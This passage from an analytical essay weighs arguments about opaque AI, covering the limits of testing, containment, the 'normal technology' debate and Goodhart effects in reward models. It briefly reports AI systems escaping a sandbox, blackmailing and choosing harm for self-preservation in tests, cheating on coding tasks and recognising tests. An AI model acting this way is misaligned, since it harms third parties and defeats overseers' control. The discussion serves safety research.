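Littlewood and Strigini also distinguish the claim that a program rarely fails from the claim that it has no faults. Evidence that engineers have removed a program's bugs, or proved that it has none, bears on the second claim but does not directly support any particular failure rate above zero. The two claims have very different consequences over a long period of use. A system that fails once in a million uses will almost certainly fail at some point in ten million. If engineers are instead justifiably 99.9% sure that a design has no faults, the chance that a design fault ever causes a failure is at most 0.1%, however often people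 use the system. Black-box testing can support a claim about the failure rate, but only an understanding of the design gives much support to the claim that there are no faults.

Such understanding has limits. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody records how often a property that engineers have "proved" later turns out to be false. A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove, and Dung and Mai point out that a formal definition of safety may be so narrow that a system could meet it and still cause a catastrophe. Even a fully legible AI would be harder to certify than an adding circuit, because "never harms people" lacks the exact meaning that "adds correctly" has.

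Some researchers want to recover this kind of assurance by building AI differently. Dung and Mai describe Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions, with stated uncertainty, but would not pursue goals in the world. It would still use neural networks, so people could not simply read off how it worked, but the hope is that its makers would have less to rule out if it had no goals of its own. Other researchers hope to explain existing models. Amodei, for example, wants a kind of brain scan that would reveal a tendency to deceive.

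### Why a safe record carries over badly

A record of use has the advantage over tests of coming from real conditions. If people had used a system a billion times without a serious failure, the same 3/n bound would put its failure rate below about three in a billion, provided later use was similar and people would have noticed any failures.

However, a safety record applies to a particular system, and AI developers replace their systems often. When a carmaker changes the brakes on a car model with a good record, engineers can work out which other parts the change affects and keep relying on the record for the rest. Further training can alter any of a neural network's weights, and nobody can yet list which behaviours will stay the same. The old record is still some evidence of safety, since successive AI models have much in common, but it is hard to judge how strong that evidence is.

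New abilities also bring new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on a task for a long time. Staff saw "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations" and suspended access while they built new tests and closer monitoring. Early failures should lead to repairs in this way, but that depends on people surviving the failures, and they would not survive the worst ones. A system that is too weak to escape human control will also have no escapes on its record, whatever its goals are.

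### Assurance from outside the system

Developers who cannot vouch for a system may still be able to vouch for its containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases but could not "yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". During training, the company therefore relies on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed computing environments), and disconnects the whole cluster of machines from the internet.

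The idea is partly sound. Engineers can understand a barrier without understanding the AI it contains, so this part of a safety case can rest on a design they understand even when the AI is opaque. Several barriers should be better than one. Dung and Mai calculate how often ten protections would all fail together if each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, this happens once in ten billion times. If whatever defeats one defeats them all, it happens 10% of the time, and ten protections are no better than one. Real cases will usually lie between these extremes. A system clever enough to find a flaw in its sandbox may also be clever enough to mislead its monitor, so it is hard to assume that the two fail independently. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox and attacked another company.

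Containment also becomes harder once people want to use the system. An assistant that books travel or manages a company's software needs access to the outside world. OpenAI accepts that as access widens, it must depend more on the model's own alignment, which opacity makes hard to check. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In the guidelines, OpenAI does ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block further progress.

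### Whether the standard would forbid too much

Critics can object that this demand for proof would have ruled out most useful technology, including aircraft software, which worried the engineers who wrote about the limits of testing. In lecture slides, Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s Littlewood began asking how Airbus had turned a required one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight into a claimed fact. Nobody had demonstrated such a figure in advance. Yet the same slides describe scheduled air travel as remarkably safe, so a regulator who had insisted on the demonstration would have blocked a good technology.

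The usual reply is that the worse the possible outcome, the stronger the proof of safety should be. Engineers already follow this principle to some extent. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, prescribes stricter practices for more critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard strongly recommends statistical testing at its highest level, although the standard also acknowledges that such testing can hardly establish ultra-high reliability.

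Suppose, as a simplification, that a society will accept an average of one death per million uses of a system, and that every failure has the worst possible result. The tolerable failure rate is then one in a million divided by the number of deaths per failure. By the 3/n bound, the number of failure-free tests needed to support that rate is three million times the number of deaths per failure.

| Deaths from one failure | Tolerable failure rate | Clean tests needed |
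|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 million billion | 24 million billion |

A chatbot that recommends films falls well below the top row and can go on sale after modest testing. Aircraft software lies near the middle, where tests alone are already inadequate, so engineers also rely on a design they understand and cautious early use. No amount of testing could realistically support the bottom row. A developer there would need to understand the system or limit what it can do, since a less harmful worst outcome requires less proof. The reply therefore rules out very little of today's technology and applies mainly to systems that could cause a catastrophe.

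The critic can reasonably ask how anyone knows that a system belongs in the bottom row. Opacity makes this harder to settle because it hides evidence of danger as well as evidence of safety. If imagining a catastrophe were enough, any invention could face an impossible test, so the critic's opponents need some independent reason to take the outcome seriously, such as evidence about what the system can do. Capabilities are easier to measure than goals. A system that has broken into a computer network has shown that it can, and a rule based on capabilities can be applied without knowing the system's goals.

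OpenAI has moved towards such a rule. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set threshold of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first threshold, they want the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the model, which OpenAI has found harder as models improve. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI had already applied a similar rule to itself in August, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run to gather more evidence of alignment, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

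The history of software certification suggests how such a rule might fail. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the aviation practice of the time as requiring a very low chance of failure, conceding that nobody could prove it, and then accepting other, insufficient evidence. Some people called this summary a caricature. A safety case for an opaque AI could fail in the same way, with a long document accepted in place of knowledge that nobody has. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to state openly how much confidence the evidence supports. If that is too little, the remaining options are to forgo the system or knowingly accept a larger risk. They regarded the level of acceptable risk as a social and political decision that technical evidence could not settle.

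## The view that opacity is common and manageable

Sceptics of AI catastrophe think that people have seldom fully understood the things they rely on, and have seldom needed to. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Farmers improved their herds for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, and nobody can fully explain the price of bread. People judged each of these by its results and restrained it where it did harm. Sceptics see neural networks as another useful technology that nobody fully understands, and they do not think opacity alone is a reason to expect disaster.

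The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and expect people to stay in control of it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue directly against Yudkowsky and Soares's case. They have a stake in the answer, since they write for Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by reporting that their critics think the company's work will destroy the world.

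### Medicines judged by results

Medicine is probably the sceptics' best example, because the stakes are high and doctors admit how much they don't know. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. But plausible explanations have badly misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until a series of trials disproved it. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and retinol to try to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because those participants were developing more cancer, and dying more often, than the ones who took neither.

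Some medical ethicists conclude that hospitals should not insist on AI they can explain. If an opaque program detects a disease more reliably than any transparent one, banning it leaves some patients undiagnosed. An experienced doctor's judgement is fairly opaque too, since she often can't say exactly how she weighed a patient's age against his other illnesses. These ethicists would still restrict each program to the task for which it had been shown to work in trials, and keep checking it as conditions changed. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque programs that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

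The restriction to a tested task is important. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as *less* likely to die than other patients. The rating matched the hospital records because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. But a hospital that used the rating to decide whom to send home would have denied them that care. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that let them see and adjust how asthma affected the score.

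Drug regulators also accept the limits of testing. By the 3/n rule, a trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect shows only that it probably affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. This uncertainty is tolerable because a drug harms only the people exposed to it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. Thalidomide, which went on sale as a sedative in the late 1950s, injured thousands of babies because its makers had not established that it was safe in pregnancy. The wave of injuries ended after it came off the market. Judging the drug by its results eventually worked, though only after terrible harm, because the injuries were visible and a drug can't prevent its own withdrawal.

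### Breeding, markets and companies

Selective breeding is a closer comparison than medicine, because it is an optimisation process. Breeders keep the animals that score best on some trait and let them reproduce, much as training keeps the adjustments that improve a score. Breeders also get traits they did not select for, such as the weak legs and failing hearts of many chickens bred for fast growth.

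Unlike a drug, an animal has aims of its own and can escape. In 1957 swarms of African honeybees escaped from a breeding project in Brazil, and by 1990 their hybrid descendants had reached Texas. They have killed people, and nobody has been able to remove them. But beekeepers learned to handle them, because the bees defend their hives fiercely but never devise ways around beekeepers' precautions.

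Markets are far more powerful. Nobody can list all the reasons behind a price, which depends on the knowledge and wishes of millions of people. Competition pushes producers hard towards whatever pays and gives them little reason to protect things that have no price, such as clean air. In that sense a market optimises a proxy for human welfare.

People have nonetheless found ways to restrain markets without understanding them in detail. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9%, mostly within minutes. An automatic rule then paused trading for five seconds in a heavily traded contract linked to share prices, and prices began to recover. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. The pause worked anyway, because the exchange controlled the platform where the contract was traded and none of the trading programs was searching for a way round the rule.

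The table compares these cases with companies and with the kind of AI that worries the pessimists.

| | Is it opaque? | Does it optimise? | How powerful is it? | What keeps it in check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug with an unknown mechanism | Yes, though trials reveal its common effects | No | Affects those exposed to it | Trials, limited doses, withdrawal |
| Selectively bred animal | Largely, for most of history | Breeding does; the animal pursues simple aims | Usually local, but it can spread | Fences, culling, human foresight |
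| Market | Yes, in its details | Yes, towards whatever pays | Very great | Law, trading pauses, the needs of the people in it |
| Company | Partly; outsiders can demand records and question staff | Yes, imperfectly, for profit | Great | Law, rivals, staff, customers |
| Highly capable AI, as pessimists imagine it | Yes | Yes, for a goal that training gave it | Greater than humanity's | Possibly nothing |

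None of the familiar cases has all the features in the last row. Drugs do not search for ways to reach a goal, bred animals are weak planners, markets have no plan of their own, and investigators can learn a lot about what a company is doing. The comparisons therefore refute the idea that opacity is dangerous by itself, but they do not show what happens when a single system is opaque, pursues a goal and is stronger than those who would restrain it. Sceptics can fairly add that no existing AI fits the last row either.

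### Thompson's evolved circuit

Engineering also has an example of a product whose maker did not know why it worked. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, published an experiment with a chip whose wiring a computer could rearrange. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. He left the design to the computer, which generated random layouts, scored each one on the task, and bred new layouts from the best, with small random changes.

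After several thousand generations, a patch of 100 cells could distinguish the tones almost perfectly without a clock, the regular pulse that engineers normally use to keep time on such a chip. A few cells had no wired route to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. They presumably influenced their neighbours through some physical side effect in the silicon. The circuit also worked less well outside a narrow range of temperatures, or on another part of the same chip.

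Thompson had the full wiring diagram but still could not say exactly how the circuit worked, so his experiment is a clear example of having access to a system without understanding it. It also shows that a search can exploit features of its surroundings that nobody meant it to use, and that a design that works under one set of conditions may fail under others.

Thompson's circuit is not evidence of danger, since it had no goals and could only tell two tones apart. Later analysis also explained much of its behaviour. Thompson then evolved circuits on several chips at different temperatures, so that only layouts that worked under all those conditions would survive. A sceptic would call this a model of how to manage opacity by finding out where a system fails and widening the tests. The method is good for a tone detector, whose failures are harmless.

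### Whether the argument proves too much about companies

Companies are the most awkward comparison for pessimists. Katja Grace, who later co-wrote the black-box argument, took the standard case for existential risk from AI and replaced the AI systems with corporations. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, found that most of it still seemed to work:

1. Any given company is likely to pursue goals, because that is profitable.
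2. Its goals are likely to be bad for humanity. Nobody knows how to give a company exactly the values that people have, and one that cares only about revenue may serve its owners well until it is strong enough to harm society openly.
3. Companies can do things far beyond any individual's ability, so a set of badly motivated ones could take control of the future.

Yet people do not generally expect companies to end the human race. If the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about companies, it needs a further premise before anyone should trust it about AI. Grace mentions a few possible differences, such as that companies consist of humans, or that they are not clever or coherent enough. She argues that anyone who relies on such a difference has to add it to the argument and defend it.

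The most obvious difference is that companies are made of people. Employees can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign, and they want to go on living. A company without workers or customers would also have nothing to do. This explains well why no company tries to exterminate humanity, but it gives much less reason to expect companies to avoid smaller harms. Cigarette makers found plenty of willing staff for decades after researchers linked smoking to lung cancer. As a company hands more work to AI systems, it also has fewer people who might refuse an order.

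Another reply is that companies act slowly. They decide through meetings and contracts, which gives others time to respond, whereas an AI might think thousands of times faster than its opponents. But slowness has not always helped. Oil companies sold leaded petrol for American cars from the 1920s until a ban took effect in 1996, although public health experts had warned against it at the start. Fast thinking may also be less useful than it seems, since an AI that needs a factory would still have to wait for it to be built.

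The third reply is that governments can regulate companies. They can fine a firm, break it up or jail its directors, and investigators can demand its emails and question its staff. Opacity makes a difference here, because nobody can yet extract a reliable account of a neural network's reasons in the same way. But companies hide things too. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in America with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. University researchers uncovered the problem by measuring the exhaust on the road, and the company confessed in 2015. The fact that a fairly simple deception took about six years to expose supports the worry about opacity. However, the researchers did not need to read the software to expose it, which suggests that opaque systems can be checked by their behaviour.

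Each reply identifies a real difference, but only a difference of degree. The danger from AI then depends on how much faster AI systems are than companies, how little they depend on people, and how much harder they are to investigate. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to go through an intermediate period in which they resemble Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off but which could not easily take over the world. Whether people could use such a period to correct faulty systems is a separate question. Grace herself ended up thinking that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she did not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

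### Control without understanding

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people could manage an opaque system by limiting its power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing without limit, but deny that power has to grow with them. Pessimists mostly hope to ensure that an extremely powerful system would have the right goals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent any system from becoming that powerful.

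Their methods come largely from older branches of engineering. Operators can audit a system before using it and monitor it afterwards. They can give it access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. None of this requires knowing what goals the system has. In a September 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that controlling AI in this way did not even seem particularly hard.

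They also expect ordinary business caution to filter out bad systems. Their hypothetical example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will shut it down and redesign it, and nobody will put it in charge of a factory. Their real example is self-driving cars. Waymo, known for caution, became the leader in safety, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. Grace adds that opacity itself slows adoption, because people have reason to avoid a system whose values they cannot check and will often choose a person with simpler tools who does the job nearly as well.

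This filter catches systems that misbehave openly, but it would miss one that behaved well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that defenders can examine a system's internals and use other AIs to help. But they also say the value of examining internals depends on how the system is built and how much people invest in interpretability, so their plan for managing opaque systems partly depends on making them less opaque.

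Narayanan and Kapoor's guide places the risks of AI at deployment, which leaves many opportunities to intervene after a system exists. However, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a sandbox and attacked another company while OpenAI was testing them. *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the original essay, disputes, among other claims, that control is sufficient without alignment.

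The reply also rejects the category of "speculative risk", in which Narayanan and Kapoor place catastrophic misalignment, meaning a risk that may turn out to be zero once people know more. Early in 2025, for instance, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. The category is sensible, but it does not make a risk small, and astronomers were right to keep watching YR4 while the figure stood at 2%. They also had telescopes that could resolve the doubt in time, whereas the equivalent tools for opaque AI are still being developed.

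### Whether AI is too unpredictable to be normal

Several critics accept that AI will change the economy slowly but deny that its dangers are ordinary. Prospect (2025) objected that AI is "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. The journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI is abnormal because its risks emerge unexpectedly and even its developers don't know what they will be. He thought this justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

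Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI could be misused, but objected that restrictions on release burden companies and the public because of what a few criminals might do, often before there is clear evidence of harm. They also doubted that such restrictions would last, because the main techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could focus on enriched uranium. They would rather spread defences across society so that it can withstand many kinds of attack.

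This is a reasonable response to ignorance, since a society that can absorb shocks need not predict each one. It helps less if the worst shock is too large to absorb. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that attackers, unlike businesses, can use a new capability without a slow process of adoption. The same would be true of an AI that had escaped its operators. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan repeated that he expects AI to transform society over decades rather than months. For these reasons, that expectation is more reassuring about jobs than about loss of control. *AI is not normal technology* makes the broader objection that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first and still not resemble those of earlier technologies.

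### Whether the pessimists' theory can be tested

Barnett and colleagues think the main fault in the pessimists' case is that no observation could count against it. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, often after giving them new tools, yet hardly anyone catches the systems plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in a passage Barnett and colleagues quote, that friendly talk is weak evidence about a model's motives, because developers kept training the model until it talked that way.

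Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies are consistent with both generosity and a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second explanation seriously without some specific sign of murderous intent. They say that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences, and none about the systems that come before, is unfalsifiable for practical purposes, though they do not demand that pessimists produce an actual hostile superintelligence.

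The example of the coworker's cookies shows that suspicion needs a reason, but it doesn't show that trust can do without one. A poisoner would also bring cookies, so bringing them is weak evidence of kindness, just as passing a test is weak evidence about an AI that can recognise tests. We trust the coworker mainly because poisoning was very unlikely to begin with, given our long experience of colleagues who brought food without poisoning anyone. We have no comparable record with superhuman systems from which to estimate the starting odds.

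The best answer to the charge is that people can test the theory's parts even if they cannot safely test its conclusion. Researchers can already study, in small systems, whether training produces goals that its designers did not intend. If they learned to read the goals of very capable models and kept finding the intended ones, the pessimistic case would be much weaker. This answer would be stronger if pessimists said in advance which results would change their minds, because a theory that fits either outcome gains no support from the one that occurs. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make language models friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with it.

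The optimists' view is also somewhat hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change anyone's opinion of their framework. They admit that the framework can seem almost tautological to people who share it. But they have made two fairly definite predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

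Even these predictions leave room for argument. Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make people nearly perfect forecasters, and they replied that they meant people equipped with tools, including AI. The human forecasters in the comparison therefore improve whenever AI does. An AI that beat professionals at raising money for charity might not settle the prediction about persuasion because, as they note, people often donate willingly.

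They also say they would be more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself repeatedly. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor listed in *At a glance* a new essay arguing, from two case studies, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. That evidence is relevant but could go out of date quickly.

Neither side has persuaded the other with facts about current AI, which is unsurprising if they already agree on most of those facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. The optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about present facts. They differed mostly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what, such as whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, but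 the pattern fits this dispute, where both sides have seen the same chatbots.

### Whether the faults so far look human

Barnett and colleagues' other main charge concerns the faults that AI systems have already shown. In their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident that they think support their theory of "alien drives". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests. In a scenario that Anthropic made up, several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and chatbots drew some users into delusion or suicide.

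Barnett and colleagues see all of this as human behaviour, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people. They argue that if AI systems have roughly human morals, superhuman AI systems should be no more alarming than superhumanly clever people, whom Yudkowsky and Soares seem willing to create.

This argument is in some tension with the charge of unfalsifiability. If human-looking faults count against the theory of alien drives, then the theory does make predictions about present systems. Barnett and colleagues could reasonably answer that its supporters draw predictions from it only when the predictions are convenient.

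The resemblance is also weaker evidence of human motives than it seems. Developers train language models on human writing, so almost any motive would be expressed in human terms, just as an actor playing a jealous husband can be convincing without feeling jealous. Human-looking faults are therefore likely whether or not the underlying motives are human, which also weakens these incidents as evidence of alien motives.

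Human motives would not be especially comforting either. A system that resorts to blackmail to avoid replacement is behaving as some people would, and history has plenty of examples of the harm such people do when nobody can stop them. The usual safeguard against bad people is that others of similar ability outnumber them. Superhumanly clever people might escape that safeguard too, so comparing AI to them is reassuring only if they would be safe.

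Some faults look less human. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that models behave very strangely when given unusual text designed to defeat their training. Barnett and colleagues reply that a future superintelligence would have no reason to live in an environment designed to confuse it. That will usually be true, but a system that searches hard for whatever scores highest by its own measure may find such strange inputs on its own, as the imaginary system Mink did when it came to prefer strings of nonsense to conversation.

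## Whether harder optimisation of an imperfect measure does more harm

A hard enough search for a high score can find options that score well for the wrong reasons. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimise it. We can't tell from the law how bad the result will be. Optimising a flawed measure harder might bring less benefit than the score suggests, no benefit, or real damage. Only real damage would support the broad claim that powerful opaque optimisers will probably lead to catastrophe.

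### When errors are mild

Suppose that each option has a true value V, and that a proxy gives it the score

U = V + E,

where E is the proxy's error. A search generates some options and picks the one with the highest U. The options might be a chatbot's possible answers to a question, with V as how much each would help the user and U as the rating from a network that imitates human raters.

In the simplest case, V and E are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the two have the same distribution, neither is likelier than the other to account for a high total. On average, then, each contributes half of it:

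expected V, given U = U / 2.

The score U has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winning option scores about 4.6 and has a true value of about 2.3, half its score. Selecting with a perfect measure would have yielded an option worth 3.2. But an option picked at random is worth 0 on average, so the search still helps a lot. Searching a million options raises the expected value to 3.4.

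A noisier proxy does not change this pattern. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for errors and values with mean 0 is

expected V, given U = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the errors have nine times the variance of the true values, the proxy overstates the winner's value tenfold, and the best of 1,000 is worth only about 1.0. That is disappointing, but a higher score still always predicts a higher true value.

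### When extreme errors are common enough

Extreme values are so rare under the normal distribution that a draw above 10 occurs about once in 10²³ tries. Other distributions have *heavy tails*, in which the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², for any x of at least 1. An error above 10 then occurs once in 100 tries. If V is still normal, an option that scores 12 almost certainly scores that high because of error.

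The table shows the expected true value of the option with the highest score.

| Options searched | Perfect measure | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | less than 0.01 |

When the measure's errors are heavy-tailed, some searching improves the true value of the option chosen, but much more searching undoes that gain. As the search continues, it turns up ever larger errors, and differences in true value then hardly affect which option scores highest.

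Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this pattern is general. If the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, expected V falls back to its ordinary average as the required score rises without limit. If the errors have light enough tails and V has no upper bound, expected V instead grows without limit. The outcome depends on how heavy the errors' tail is relative to V's. The argument for U/2 above didn't use the shape of the bell curve, so it would also hold if V and E shared the same heavy tail.

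The result called "catastrophic Goodhart" describes a lost benefit rather than a disaster. A chatbot affected by it would give answers no more helpful than those it gave before optimisation. Helpfulness can still decline on the way to that point, as the last column of the table shows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that when true values and errors both have power-law tails and the errors' tail is thicker, higher scores go with lower true values among the top-scoring options. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that errors are independent of true values. Dependence made no fundamental difference when both had light tails, but they also constructed an example with heavy-tailed errors in which optimisation did harm.

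Developers usually try to limit such problems by penalising a model for drifting from its original behaviour. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how probable each output is before and after training. For new probabilities P(x) and old probabilities Q(x), it is

KL = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)).

Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Roughly speaking, a model could answer normally except that, once in a million answers, it produces one that the proxy overrates by a billion points. Its average score would rise by a thousand points, even though its behaviour had hardly changed.

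Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, networks that rate a chatbot's answers. The ratings looked light-tailed overall, and an automated search for strings of text with extreme ratings found none that a chatbot could exploit without drifting far from its original behaviour. This is mildly reassuring, but both reward models were small, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights, and light-tailed ratings are evidence, not proof, of light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues add that real errors probably depend on the true values, whereas their favourable theorems assume the two are independent.

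### When the measure leaves something out

True value can fall much further when a proxy omits something that competes with what it counts. Imagine a town with 100 units of water a day, of which a factory gets x and households get y. Suppose that the town's true utility is

V = log₁₀ x + log₁₀ y,

so a tenfold increase in either supply is worth one point. A planning system controls the water and maximises the factory's output, which depends only on x. If the factory starts with 10 units, V is about 2.95. Sending it more water helps at first, and V peaks at about 3.4 when each side gets 50 units. After that the town loses. V is 2 when the factory gets 99 units, 1 when it gets 99.9, and 0 when it gets 99.99. Each time the households' remaining supply shrinks tenfold, the town loses another point, while the factory gains almost nothing. There is no lower limit.

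Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and a robot maximises a fixed proxy that covers only some of them. For any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually takes the world below it, given these assumptions:

- Resources are limited, so no attribute can keep rising unless another falls.
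- A change that goes far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for people.
- The proxy always rises with the attributes it covers, so the robot never has enough of them.
- The robot keeps going until it has pushed the proxy as high as it can go.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.

The third and fourth assumptions are the easiest to deny. The planner has no reason to send 99 units of water to a factory that can use only 60, and most real optimisers stop long before they reach the best possible score. The unlimited loss also depends on the scale. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommendation website that optimises advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but neglects diversity and the well-being of the community. The example caps the sum of the four attributes' squares at 100, so total utility can never fall below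 −20, though it still ends up lower than it began.

A proxy can also go badly wrong without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy gives a large reward for the true goal and a small one for an intermediate state on the way there. After reaching the goal, the agent must go a long time without reward, so an agent that maximises its average reward stays in the intermediate state permanently.

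### Why competence might make it worse

These models explain how value can be lost, but not why a powerful system in particular would cause a catastrophe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that the danger comes from competence. They compare a robot that moves at random, which will probably fall over and lie there harmlessly, with a superintelligent robot that competently pursues a random goal. The second robot might rearrange the whole world to suit its goal, and very few arrangements of the world are good for people.

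This makes a fall in value "back to the average" less reassuring for a superhuman system than for a chatbot, because an average chatbot answer is harmless, while an average outcome out of everything a superhuman system could bring about might not be.

Marklund and colleagues then ask how much people would have to tell such a system about their preferences to make its goal safe. Let s be the lowest value that counts as safe, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. Let q be slightly more than the expected value of pursuing a random goal. Let p be the chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the circumstances it might face and taking the easiest outcome. The proxy must then contain at least

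(1/p) × [s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about what people want. The part in square brackets roughly reflects how much it takes to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the system needs a long list of alternatives. If s is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the total is about 4 billion bits. A rater who chooses the better of two answers supplies at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 4 billion such choices.

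Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People don't think this way, since someone who learns that poisoning one river is bad can infer that poisoning another is bad too. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, arguing that p will usually stay tiny because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But suppose that a few broad categories, such as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt", capture most of what people care about. A capable system could nearly always reach some outcome in such a category, so p would be large and little information would be needed. Whether the theorem supports the broad claim therefore depends on how well a proxy generalises to outcomes that nobody has rated, which can be tested only by experiment.

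### Experiments with reward models

Experimenters can rarely measure true value directly, because human judgements are slow and expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion weights, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its ratings as the truth. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised a chatbot's answers against the smaller models.

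They used two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n*, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, which leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's ratings serve as the reward that changes the weights. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the chatbot's original behaviour, and R for the improvement in the gold rating. The best-fitting curves were

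R = d (α − β d) for best-of-n, and

R = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. For best-of-n the peak is at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The proxy's own ratings meanwhile continue to climb. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

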